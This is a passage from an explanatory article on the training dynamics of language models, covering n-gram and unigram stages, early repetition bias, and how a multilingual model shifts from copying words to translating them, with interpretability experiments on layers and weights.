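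log *P*(model) ≈ *a* + *b*₁ × log *P*(unigram) + *b*₅ × log *P*(5-gram) + *b*ₛ × similarity.

The last term measures how close a word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it, using lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The three predictors explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities.

That figure is a peak from early in training. The regression explained the most variance, 86% to 98% depending on the model, when word frequency had its strongest effect. The figure therefore describes models that had hardly begun to use the context. The fit then dropped sharply, but even in the largest models the three predictors still explained at least half of the variance.

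The coefficients change in three phases during training. In the first, *b*₁ rises steeply while *b*₅ dips slightly below zero. In the second, *b*₁ falls and *b*₅ rises. In the third, both level off. The unigram coefficient, *b*₁, stays above zero even late in training, so the models still give common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would justify.

A similar shift occurs when models learn facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used *n*-gram statistics to predict how strongly Pythia models favour the correct answer to a factual prompt. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, the best-fitting weights moved from unigrams to bigrams and trigrams during training.

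### Do the models compute *n*-gram probabilities?

These correlations don't show that a network stores or calculates *n*-gram probabilities, partly because correlation ignores scale. If a model's log-probabilities were always half the bigram log-probabilities plus a constant, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would give likely words far too little probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would reflect this difference.

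Bigram probabilities also contain word frequencies. The logarithm of a bigram probability splits into two parts:

log *P*(*w* | *v*) = log *P*(*w*) + log [*P*(*w* | *v*) / *P*(*w*)].

The second part measures how much more often *w* occurs after *v* than it does overall. In the invented text, "York" is 2,000 times more probable after "New" than in general. The predictions of a model that had learned only the first part would still correlate somewhat with bigram probabilities.

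*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separated the two parts with probes, small regression models used to estimate a quantity from a network's internal states. In both language models tested, word frequency was the easiest quantity to recover. The part specific to a word pair or triple was much harder to recover than the full bigram or trigram probability, so recovering the full probability is weak evidence that the specific part can be recovered too.

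The 5-gram scores also mix probabilities for sequences of several lengths. When a five-word sequence did not occur in the training text, Michaelov and colleagues used the probability for the last four words multiplied by 0.4, and shortened the sequence again if necessary. This probably happened often, since they had excluded sentences found in the training text.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used a more direct test by changing the text. They generated some sequences in which every token was drawn at random according to its overall frequency, and others in which each token depended only on the one before it. They measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on both. On the first kind of text, no strategy can beat predicting from the overall frequencies, provided the model has learned them accurately. A model whose predictions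 depend on the context will do worse.

The loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for the unigram text than for the bigram text. The rise suggests that the models had started to rely on patterns in real text that the artificial text lacks. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of the passage it is processing. At late checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, the loss fell from the beginning of a sequence to its end, as this explanation predicts.

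This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that early models depend on simple statistics, but it does not show how the network produces its predictions. It places the bigram stage several hundred steps earlier than the correlations do, so the order of the stages is much better established than their timing.

### Evidence from inside the network

Michaelov and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence from inside language models. Elena Voita and colleagues found that some neurons in Meta's OPT models respond only to a few particular *n*-grams. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions on their own.

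Researchers kept a model's weights fixed and trained a mask that decides which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The training rewarded masks for making the remaining network match bigram probabilities and penalised them for keeping many weights. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that encode and decode tokens) were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions, compared with about 0.63 for the complete model. The largest share of these weights was in the first feedforward block.

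When Chang and Bergen removed only these weights, the model's loss rose sharply. When they did the same to GPT-2 large, it produced only line breaks. Removing the same number of random weights, spread across the layers in the same proportions, had almost no effect.

The set of weights can keep getting better at reproducing bigrams even as the complete model's predictions become less bigram-like. In the 1-billion-parameter model, these weights reproduced bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model's predictions were most bigram-like.

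Chang and Bergen examine a serious weakness in their method. Training a mask is a search powerful enough to find a bigram predictor in a network that never learned one. With no penalty on size, they reached a correlation of 0.987 in the trained model and 0.896 in a model with random weights. The random model's correlation rose to 0.986 when they gave it only the trained weights for encoding and decoding tokens. The search could evidently succeed without most of the trained layers.

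The removal experiment shows that the selected weights matter, but removing them destroyed almost all of the model's abilities, not just its knowledge of word pairs. Chang and Bergen do not claim that a complete model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

For word frequencies, the internal evidence is somewhat stronger. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that the final layer of trained models contains a single direction that encodes them. If **W** is the matrix that converts the final internal state into logits, there is a vector **d** for which

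softmax(**Wd**) ≈ unigram distribution.

The internal state **y** splits into two perpendicular parts, **y** = λ**d** + **rest**, where λ measures how strongly the prediction depends on word frequency. In Pythia models, the direction **d** is missing before training and appears within the first few hundred to few thousand steps, which fits the timing of the unigram stage.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models use the direction by changing λ while a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved school mathematics problems. Multiplying λ by 0.65 removed 14.3% of the model's errors, while increasing it made the results worse. On one problem, the original model continued with a comma and left the host of a party out of its count. With a smaller λ, it continued with "invited" and got the answer right. Eight other models also improved at their best setting, but only one of those improvements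 was statistically significant. The intervention shows that a finished model can rely on this direction. Liu and colleagues did not try it on early checkpoints, where word frequency dominates the predictions.

### Why early models repeat one token

Early in training, models choose common tokens and also output the same one over and over. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this repetition bias in small transformers trained on simple tasks with numbers. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For an input that begins 3, 5, 14, the correct output begins 3, 8, 2.

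The loss in this task falls a little, stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. During the plateau the model gets the first number right, since that only requires copying, and fills most of the remaining positions with repeated numbers. Gopalani and Hu measured repetition as

ρ = (number of neighbouring outputs that are equal) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the length of the output. It was low before training and rose to about 0.8 within the first 50 steps. For 16 outputs, that means about 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were equal.

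The internal states at different positions became nearly identical at the same time. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) = (**h**ᵢ · **h**ⱼ) / (|**h**ᵢ| |**h**ⱼ|),

which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Leaving out the first output position, the average reached about 0.95. The network computes its logits from these states, so if the states at two positions point the same way, the same token tends to come out on top at both.

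Attention was the bottleneck in this task. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the model's attention to the relevant input numbers by ten from the start of training, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the model learned the task sooner. Reducing that attention had the opposite effect. Starting with the attention weights of a fully trained model removed the plateau almost entirely, but starting with a fully trained feedforward block did not help.

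Repetition in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. In another task, the correct output never contained the same number twice in a row. The model's early outputs also avoided such repeats, but they still used only a few different numbers. Gopalani and Hu suspect that repetitive sequences are easier for a transformer to learn, but they leave open why the internal states collapse.

They found the same two signs in large language models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and let each model generate eight tokens. The average similarity of the internal states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Under greedy decoding, many answers were just one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity was about 0.93 at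 step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600.

Repeating a token makes the text before different positions more alike, which could itself raise the similarity. But the results barely changed when Gopalani and Hu sampled tokens instead of decoding greedily. They altered attention only in the small models, so the evidence that slow learning of attention causes the collapse is limited to those models.

In ordinary text, repetition bias and unigram prediction probably belong to the same stage. A model that ignores the context makes the same prediction everywhere, and it minimizes its loss by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves that simple linear networks learn this kind of constant answer first if they have bias terms, which are adjustable numbers added regardless of the input.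 Under greedy decoding, a constant prediction repeats the most common token. Repetition can also occur when no token is much more common than the rest, as in the main task of Gopalani and Hu, where all the possible sums are about equally frequent.

### How repetition differs from copying

Repetition bias can look like copying because both put the same token in the text more than once. Changing the prompt shows the difference. A model that copies will answer "dance" when asked to translate "dance" and "house" when asked to translate "house", while a model with repetition bias may answer both prompts with a row of commas. In the translation test of Körner and colleagues, such commas would count as "other errors".

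Copying is harder than repetition because the model must attend to a particular position in the prompt. When Gopalani and Hu trained a small transformer only to copy its input, it still briefly produced repetitive output before it learned to copy.

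## When does a multilingual model stop copying words and start translating them?

The change is gradual, and the two behaviours overlap for a long time. The nine-language model that Körner and colleagues trained copied words most often between 7 and 15 billion tokens into its training. At around 11 billion tokens, while copying was still near its peak, it first correctly translated words that share no tokens with their translations. When training ended at 37 billion tokens, it translated about a third of the test items correctly and still copied many of the others.

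### The model and the test

The model is a transformer with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. Half of its training text was English. French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Japanese each made up a sixteenth.

Körner and colleagues searched the training data at 51 points for sentences with the same meaning in two languages, to estimate how much translated text it contained by accident. The average rate ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish, and it hardly changed during training. So a sudden increase in such sentences did not cause the model to start translating.

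The test used 125 concepts from an existing multilingual word list, 100 to test the model and 25 as examples in the prompts. The concepts include verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns, and range from very common English words to moderately rare ones. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly used simple, frequent nouns. Many words have more than one accepted translation, so both "tanzen" (the verb) and "Tanz" (the noun) count as correct for "dance".

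A prompt looks like this, with four more example pairs in the middle:

```
English: "field" - Deutsch: "Feld"
[four more pairs]
English: "dance" - Deutsch: "
```

The prompt ends with an open quotation mark, and the model continues from there.

Körner and colleagues also ran a repetition test, in which both sides of the prompt are in the same language and the right answer is the word itself. This separates the model's ability to copy the right word from its tendency to copy when it should translate, two things the translation test mixes together.

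### From copying the examples to copying the question

The model's first copying error was context copying, in which it repeats a word from one of the examples. For instance, it might answer "Feld" when asked for the German for "dance". This error rose to 33.6% of all outputs at 6.7 billion tokens, about 18% of the way through training, then declined for the rest of the run.

Source word copying, which here means answering "dance", began to rise later and overtook context copying after 7.5 billion tokens. Körner and colleagues see this as progress because the model now attends to the right part of the prompt. Unlike "Feld", which is in the right language but has the wrong meaning, "dance" has the right meaning in the wrong language.

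The repetition test supports their reading. Context copying was even more common there at first, but it faded faster, and by 9.5 billion tokens the model repeated the right word 94.1% of the time. From then on, it could almost always find and repeat the right word, so when it answered "dance" in the translation test, it had evidently found the word to translate but did not assign any German word a higher probability.

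The nine-language model already had a general grasp of German by this point. It preferred the grammatical sentence over the ungrammatical one in more than 90% of pairs in each of six European languages. These pairs mostly test whether the verb agrees with its subject, which is fairly easy. Models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on such pairs across European languages. Still, the nine-language model had learned a good deal about each of these languages separately before it could reliably connect their words.

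The first translations that shared no tokens with the source word appeared after about 11 billion tokens of training, or 30% of the way through. Körner and colleagues start their second phase at this point. Wrong copies then became steadily rarer, and accuracy rose to 32.1% by the end of training.

That average covers very different kinds of word pair. The hardest are the 77.1% that share no tokens, and the published figures allow a rough estimate for them. Before 11 billion training tokens, all correct answers had to come from pairs with identical words (4.4%) or partial overlap (18.5%), so accuracy could not have exceeded 22.9%.

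At the end of training, the model got about 90% of the pairs with identical words right, which contributes about 4 percentage points to its overall accuracy of 32.1%. Even if it got every pair with partial overlap right, that would add only 18.5 points. At least 9.6 points therefore came from pairs without shared tokens, so the model translated at least 12% of those pairs correctly. It did better on pairs with more overlap, so its accuracy on pairs without any was at most its average on all non-identical pairs, about 29%, which is still modest for the ability that defines the second phase.

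### How common was copying at its peak?

Körner and colleagues report that copying peaked at 56.3% of outputs and 53.2% of errors. These figures can't both count only wrong copies, so the first may include copies that happened to be correct translations.

This would narrow the gap but not close it. At most 4.4% of outputs can be correct copies. At the 56.3% peak, then, at least 51.9% of outputs were wrong copies. If all 4.4% were correct copies, errors made up at most 95.6% of outputs. Copying's share of errors was therefore at least

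51.9 / 95.6 = 54.3%,

which is still above 53.2%. If the model made fewer correct copies, or gave other correct answers as well, the share would be higher still.

The figures are consistent if 53.2% is also a share of all outputs but excludes correct copies. Correct copies could then account for the difference of 3.1 percentage points. This reading is an inference from the arithmetic, because the paper describes the number as a share of errors. If it is right, copying made up a larger share of errors than the paper reports. With an accuracy of 8%, for example, the share would have been 53.2 / 92, or about 58%.

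The main finding holds either way. If the 56.3% figure is correct, the model answered more than half of all prompts with a wrong copy at the peak, so copying was by far the most common error, at least when context copying and source word copying are counted together.

### Why words with shared tokens come first

"Ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, so a model can translate it correctly by copying it, without knowing what it means. This explains why the model did well on such pairs as soon as it could copy, long before it could translate without copying.

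Early in the second phase, accuracy on these pairs dipped slightly. Körner and colleagues connect the dip to the model's growing tendency to suppress copying. If so, the change that corrected many errors also temporarily introduced a few.

Partial overlap helps in a less obvious way. The probability of a two-token word is

*P*(word) = *P*(first token | prompt) × *P*(second token | prompt, first token).

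A tokenizer might split the Spanish "universidad" into "univers" + "idad" and the Portuguese "universidade" into "univers" + "idade". When the prompt calls for a Portuguese translation, copying makes the first token probable, and a model that knows Portuguese spelling will then favour "idade". The model can therefore translate the word correctly with a copied token and some knowledge of Portuguese. By contrast, copying from the English "dance" does not make any token of the German "tanzen" more probable.

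The same two steps can explain why the model translates "irrtümlich" as "irréparable", but here it continues "irr" into a word with a different meaning. Partial overlap helps only when the most likely word with the shared beginning is also the translation.

The errors also differed by overlap. Source word copying was more common for pairs with partial overlap than for pairs with none. For pairs without overlap, context copying was more common and faded more slowly. Shared tokens seem to draw the model towards the source word, both helping and hurting its translations.

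Copying may not be the only reason why pairs with overlap come first. Körner and colleagues cite Julie Kallini and colleagues, who trained bilingual models with different amounts of shared vocabulary. Shared tokens helped a model transfer what it had learned from one language to the other even when the tokens had different meanings in the two languages, which copying the right answer can't explain. Words with shared tokens also come mostly from related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, which have similar grammar and word formation, and the test does not separate these influences.

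Word frequency is a surprisingly poor guide to when the model learns to translate a word, and so is how often the word appears near its translation. Körner and colleagues counted how often the model had encountered each source word, each translation, and the two within 150 characters of each other. They excluded pairs that the model could get right by copying and pairs that it never got right. For the remaining pairs, the three counts together explained only 8.7% of the variance in when the model first gave the correct translation.

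### Differences between languages

Copying is much less common between languages with different scripts. At the end of training, copying the source word still accounted for 50% and 49% of errors in the two directions between Spanish and Portuguese, and 27% and 20% between Japanese and Chinese, which share many characters. These two pairs have the most copying errors and also the most words whose correct translation is identical to the source word.

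These are shares of errors, so the figures for Spanish and Portuguese may be high partly because there were few other errors. In a harder translation direction, the same number of copies would make up a smaller share.

The model also translated better into English than out of it, which is unsurprising given how much English it had processed. To a lesser degree, it translated better into Chinese and Japanese than out of them, although it had processed no more of either than of French. Körner and colleagues suggest that the distinctive scripts of Chinese and Japanese make it easier for the model to identify which language the answer should be in. These gaps appeared around the start of the second phase. The English gap levelled off about halfway through that phase, while the other two kept growing.

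### Systems that learn from translated sentences

Models that train mainly on translated sentences go through different stages. Before general-purpose language models became common, most machine translation systems were networks trained on millions of sentence pairs. *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) tracked such systems through training. The data were 2.5 million English–Russian and 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, with a random two-thirds of each set used for training and the rest kept for analysis. The main model had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation.

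At first, the output had almost nothing to do with the source. During the first 500 training steps on English–Russian, every token the model produced was one of the ten most frequent in the target language. The model then began producing frequent word pairs and longer phrases. *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT* (Voita, 2021) illustrates this with the English sentence "six months of construction works, that's brutal". The German output first repeated the most frequent token, then became strings of common phrases, and only later included words related to the source.

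These early mistakes resemble those of ordinary language models, which also begin with frequent words and short sequences. Consistent with this, measurements inside the network showed that while the model was producing frequent phrases, its predictions depended less and less on the source sentence and more on the words it had already written. The source's influence then rose quickly, and so did translation quality.

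The next stage was close to word-by-word translation. Voita and colleagues measured this with the Kendall tau distance, which counts how many swaps of neighbouring words turn one order into another. For *n* words, the distance is

*D* = swaps / [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2],

so it is 0 when the order is the same and 1 when it is fully reversed. If a translation of a four-word sentence swaps the middle two words, *D* is 1/6, or about 0.17. Between roughly steps 6,000 and 14,000, the distance was very low. The model kept the English word order even where Russian needed a different one. In one example, Russian could not express "axis configuration" in the English order, and the model left "configuration" untranslated.

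Word order improved last, with little effect on standard scores. BLEU, the usual measure at the time, compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human one. It rose by only 0.4 points from step 40,000 to step 80,000, while the translations departed more and more from English word order, and they continued to do so after BLEU stopped rising. The same three stages appeared in an LSTM and in a decoder-only transformer, the type that Körner and colleagues trained.

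Voita and colleagues do not describe a copying stage. They did not count copies, so they may have missed one, but their setup made copying less likely. In the encoder-decoder models, the two languages had separate vocabularies, so the decoder could not output a source token again. Russian also uses a different script. In every training example, the correct continuation was a translation, so copying a word was usually a mistake. In ordinary web text, by contrast, a word that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again soon, and its translation hardly ever follows.

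However, models trained on translated sentences can still copy words. Knowles and Koehn (2018), in *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that systems with vocabularies of word pieces learn when to copy a word based on the surrounding words and features of the word itself. In contexts where copying is common, they copied even words they had learned to translate. This is good evidence that missing translations are not the only reason models copy.

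### Copying in a second multilingual model

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studied EuroLLM, another model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers deliberately included translated text in the training data, although most of the data was ordinary web text. At early checkpoints, it too seemed more likely to copy words than translate them, even when prompts asked for a translation. By the second checkpoint, it consistently copied English words when copying was the task.

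They also read through the French-to-English translations and found that some of the copies were reasonable. For example, the model answered "balustrade" for the French "balustrade", while the test expected "rail". Other copies were wrong. The model copied the French words "coin", which means "corner", and "course", which can mean "racing", presumably because both are also English words. An automatic test that checked only the language of the answer would miss these errors.

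EuroLLM is weaker evidence about timing. Körner and colleagues examined 26 of its checkpoints from a run of 4 trillion tokens. If these were evenly spaced, they would be about 150 billion tokens apart, four times the length of the nine-language run. The researchers also do not report what share of the early errors were copies. EuroLLM therefore suggests that copying comes early in other multilingual models too, but it is not evidence that the change to translation happens at a similar point.

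### How far the findings reach

With only one training run, the timing of the phases is uncertain, but their order is probably more stable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that skills emerge in a fairly consistent order, even across model families trained on different data. Körner and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that copying is among the first abilities to develop. Given this evidence, a second run seems unlikely to translate before it copies.

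The run also ended early, at 37 billion tokens, about a hundredth the length of EuroLLM's, while the model was still improving. Its final accuracy of 32.1% is therefore not a limit on what a model of this size can learn, and more training might have removed most of the remaining copying errors. Körner and colleagues argue that the early part of training is the right place to look for the change, because comparable abilities are mostly in place by the first public checkpoints of other multilingual models.

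The test probably distorts the results in both directions. Because the lists of accepted translations are incomplete, some correct answers are counted as errors, and languages with fuller lists look better than they should. None of the example pairs had the same word in both languages, which may have reduced copying. A prompt that included "ala" as an example might have led the model to copy more source words, and a prompt without examples would have left no example words to copy.

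Single-word tests are also unusually favourable to copying, because one copied word is a complete answer. Given a sentence, a model might translate most of the words but copy a difficult one and put the rest in the wrong order. Researchers could then no longer sort each answer into one category, as the word test does, and would have to count errors word by word. It is unknown whether copying would still be the most common error early in training, and whether it would stop being the most common at the same point.

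## What changes inside the model when translation replaces copying?

The nine-language model kept its ability to copy when it began to translate. The layers that favour copying did so from early in training until the end, while another way of producing answers developed alongside them and increasingly outweighed them.

Körner and colleagues attribute the model's answers to token-level copying and to a representation of meaning that the languages share. With a shared representation, "dance" and "tanzen" lead to similar internal states, and the model then generates text with that meaning in whichever language the prompt specifies.

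Since copying cannot turn "dance" into "tanzen", the model must have another way to produce such answers. It could use a representation shared across languages, or it could have learned a separate set of word associations for each pair of languages. The main reasons for preferring the shared representation come from earlier work on fully trained models.

### Evidence from trained models

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched four models for attention heads that copy. They transferred the output of one head at a time into a run where the text to be copied was missing, and checked which tokens became more probable. Some heads, which they named token induction heads, raised the probability of the next token. Others, which they named concept induction heads, raised the probability of the token after that, which suggests that these heads carried a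 whole word at once.

The researchers then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. Without its token heads, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 could no longer copy random tokens but still translated words. Without its concept heads, it translated worse but copied random tokens as well as before. When they disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia.

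In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence for a shared representation of meaning. They asked Llama-2 models to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese and estimated, at each layer, which word the model would output if it stopped there. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no sensible word stood out in the first 40. The English "flower" then dominated until about layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten.

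Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English. They prefer this interpretation to the simpler one, that the model translates by way of English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that a more multilingual model went through English less, as their interpretation would predict.

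Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea by intervening. Suppose the internal state for a word is a sum of two parts:

state = concept part + language part.

If a model represents a word's concept separately from its language, averaging the states for that word over several languages should preserve the concept and blur only the language. If the two were inseparable, the model could not use the average. The researchers averaged the states for a word such as "book" over five translation prompts in different languages and inserted the result into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. Llama-2 output the Chinese for "book", and it gave that word a higher probability than when they inserted the state from a single prompt. Several other models showed the same improvement.

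Körner and colleagues applied this test to EuroLLM checkpoints and found that averaged states already worked early in training. They also had native speakers label the answers, which showed that part of the improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning of a word. For example, the French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and averaging over languages removed the ambiguity. A higher score after averaging is therefore good evidence that languages share representations, but it overstates how much better the model translates.

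### Comparing a copy with a translation at each layer

Wendler and colleagues estimated the model's answer at each layer with a method called the logit lens. Normally, a model converts its internal state into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state after an earlier layer *L*:

logits at layer *L* = output matrix × normalised state after layer *L*.

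The softmax function then gives every token a probability *p*ₗ, with *l* = *L*.

Körner and colleagues used this to compare two candidate answers, the translation and the source word. They define the translation-over-copy margin as

*m*ₗ = log *p*ₗ(translation) − log *p*ₗ(source word).

This measure is positive when the translation has the higher log-probability and negative when the copy does. For words of several tokens, it uses the average log-probability of the tokens, each calculated given the earlier tokens of the word.

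The change in the margin from one layer to the next indicates which candidate gained ground. In this invented example, the prompt asks for the German for "dance":

| After layer | log *p*("tanzen") | log *p*("dance") | Margin | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −0.5 | |
| 13 | −8.8 | −7.3 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 14 | −8.3 | −7.1 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

Between layers 12 and 13, both words become more probable, but "dance" gains more and the margin falls by 1.0. Körner and colleagues call such a transition copy-promoting. The next transition favours translation, although "dance" is still more probable afterwards.

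The margin after the last layer is the margin after the first plus the change at each transition between layers. A model with 24 layers has 23 transitions. Suppose the margin starts at 0, three copy-promoting transitions lower it by 1 each, and the other twenty raise it by 0.1 each. The final margin is −3 + 2 = −1, and the model copies. If further training doubles the small gains to 0.2, the final margin is −3 + 4 = +1, and the model translates, even though the three copy-promoting transitions still lower the margin by 1 each.

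The nine-language model showed a similar pattern. With layers numbered from 0 to 23, Körner and colleagues found transitions that promoted copying from layer 7 to 8 and from 12 to 13, and weaker ones between layers 15 and 17. These transitions appeared while the model was learning to copy and persisted for the rest of training. Meanwhile, the translation gained a little in most layers, and these gains grew as training continued, especially near the output.

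The source word also became less probable in the upper layers during the second phase. Part of this drop is automatic, because probabilities sum to 1. If the translation's probability rises from almost 0 to 0.3 and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, the log-probability of the source word falls by about 0.36. A larger drop would suggest that something in the model specifically lowers the source word's probability.

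### What the logit lens can miss

The output matrix is suited to the states that leave the last layer, and earlier layers may use a different format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, and proposes a version that learns a correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided this version because the correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, which could erase the intermediate English predictions they were looking for. It might also erase an early preference for copying that later layers overturn.

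A drop in the margin between two layers is therefore ambiguous. The second layer may have strengthened the copy, or it may only have rewritten existing information into a form that the output matrix can decode. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may depend on information that never appears as a highly ranked token.

Körner and colleagues mention two further biases. Words with more tokens are scored over more steps, and averaging does not fully correct for this. Scores also depend on a word's script, so Japanese and Spanish scores are hard to compare directly. Changes in the margin over training are safer to interpret than its exact value, but they still reflect only what the lens can decode.

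### Tracing copying to particular weights

A model with 1.7 billion weights has far too many places to intervene, so Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND to choose among them. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) designed this method to divide a change in a model's behaviour among its weights, training examples and training steps.

Like POLCA, it multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance that the weights move, but it also splits that distance into small pushes from individual training texts. For one text and one weight, the contribution is therefore

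influence = average slope of the loss × distance that this text moved the weight.

A negative influence means that the text, acting through that weight, made the tested answer more likely. ExPLAIND averages the slope at many points between the old and new weights. This makes the influences, together with terms for the optimiser's other effects, add up to the actual change in loss. When Körner and colleagues checked this on their model, the sum differed from the actual change by less than 1% on average.

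They applied the method to a hypothetical question. They wrote simple sentences containing the test words, translated them by machine, and calculated how these sentences would have influenced the model if they had been part of its training text. For words that the model often failed to translate, they computed

*D* = influence on the copied answer − influence on the correct translation.

Suppose the sentences, acting through one group of weights, would lower the loss on "dance" by 0.03 and the loss on "tanzen" by 0.01. Then *D* = −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02. These weights favour copying, even though the sentences make both answers more probable.

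The lowest values of *D* in the first phase came from weights in layers 0 to 2, and the highest in the second phase came from weights in layers 6 to 9. Results on the real training text were compatible with this, as the layers nearest the input had the most influence on translation during the first phase.

These scores describe how learning would pass through the weights. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict the effect of changing the weights, though they found that the scores could identify weights an image classifier could do without. For the translation model, ExPLAIND supplied only candidates, which had to be tested by experiment.

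### Doubling and halving the weights

Körner and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by 2 or by 0.5 at checkpoints throughout training and repeated the translation test.

An attention head's query and key weights determine which earlier positions it attends to, and its value weights determine what information it takes from them. In layers 0 to 2, the selected weights were all value weights. Doubling them doubles what the heads add to the residual stream without directly changing where those heads attend.

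Doubling these weights made copying the dominant behaviour at every checkpoint. In the final checkpoint, both source word copying and context copying almost tripled. Halving the weights reduced exact copies in the final checkpoint from 2,203 to 964 but had little effect on context copying. Accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words where copying gives the right answer. Körner and colleagues conclude that these weights control whether the model copies.

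Halving the weights removed more than 1,200 copies but changed accuracy by only 4 points, or 288 of the 7,200 items, so most of the removed copies must have become other errors. For most of the words that the final model copied, then, weakening the copying strategy was not enough to produce the correct translation, because the model had not yet learned to translate them.

The weights in layers 6 to 9 are harder to interpret. Both doubling and halving them increased context copying throughout training. Körner and colleagues infer that these weights mainly control where the model copies from.

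Doubling and halving the selected weights could have the same effect because of how attention heads compute scores. The selection included both the query and key weights of layer 9. A head multiplies queries by keys to score each position, so doubling both multiplies the scores by four, and halving both divides them by four. Doubling then makes the head attend too narrowly and halving makes it attend too broadly, either of which could lead it to the wrong word. But disturbing any carefully adjusted part of a network can produce errors, so these errors may not mean that context copying depends on the selected weights in particular. Scaling other weights in the same layers would help test whether it does.

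In the first half of training, both doubling and halving the weights reduced source word copying. From about 20 billion tokens onwards, doubling them increased copying above its original level, and halving them made little difference. By then, the weights could apparently promote the source word but were no longer necessary for copying it. Körner and colleagues suggest that the weights had come to promote the source word as a fallback for when the model lacks a translation. The experiments show that the weights' role changed, but the fallback explanation is a conjecture.

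### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Körner and colleagues transplanted the weights of whole blocks of layers to find out when the translation mechanism forms. Earlier research had described multilingual processing in three stages, in which the lower layers convert the input language into a shared representation, the middle layers work with it, and the upper layers convert the result into the output language. Körner's team accordingly divided their model into a bottom block (layers 0–9), an intermediate block (10–15) and a top block (16–23).

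The main experiment combined the intermediate block from an earlier checkpoint with the other two blocks from the end of training. If the early intermediate block can already support translation, the fully trained blocks around it should be able to use it.

From about 10 billion tokens onwards, the mixed model translated better than the original checkpoint. Its accuracy rose steeply after the start of the second phase and then levelled off. With the intermediate block from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, it translated about 29% of words correctly, which is 90% of the final model's accuracy of 32.1%. With the block from 25 billion tokens, it translated about 31% correctly, or 98% of the final model's accuracy.

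The original checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens did worse than the mixed model, although both had the same intermediate block. The difference must therefore have come from the bottom and top blocks, or from how well the three blocks worked together. Körner and colleagues conclude from this that the ability to translate was largely in place in the intermediate layers before it appeared in the model's answers.

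The delay was limited. The mixed model's advantage was never more than 30% of the final accuracy, or about 10 percentage points, so at 18.8 billion tokens the original checkpoint must already have translated at least 19% of the words correctly. Its intermediate layers were ahead of the rest of the network, but the rest was improving too.

Some of the mixed model's accuracy may instead come from the mature blocks alone. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so information from the bottom block can reach the top block even if the intermediate layers contribute little. Accuracy did depend strongly on the age of the intermediate block, but a young block might do badly because it disrupts the signal from the bottom block. The rising curve would then partly measure how quickly the blocks become compatible. Removing the intermediate block altogether would help to separate these possibilities.

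Eichin and colleagues studied a much smaller network, a transformer that learned addition modulo 113 and went through grokking. Putting its final outer layers into earlier checkpoints consistently improved their predictions, even though the layers in between had not yet fully generalised. A high score after a swap therefore shows that the middle layers are good enough to work with the mature outer layers, though they may not have finished learning.

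The result also depends on how the model is divided into blocks. Körner and colleagues based their division partly on the logit lens and accept that no single division is correct. Their results fit the three stages only loosely, since the bottom and intermediate blocks seemed to develop at the same time.

### Does translation suppress copying?

Körner and colleagues propose that the translation mechanism, together with the bottom layers, helps to suppress wrong copies. This is a stronger claim than the other possible explanation, that copying becomes rarer only because translations become more probable than copies.

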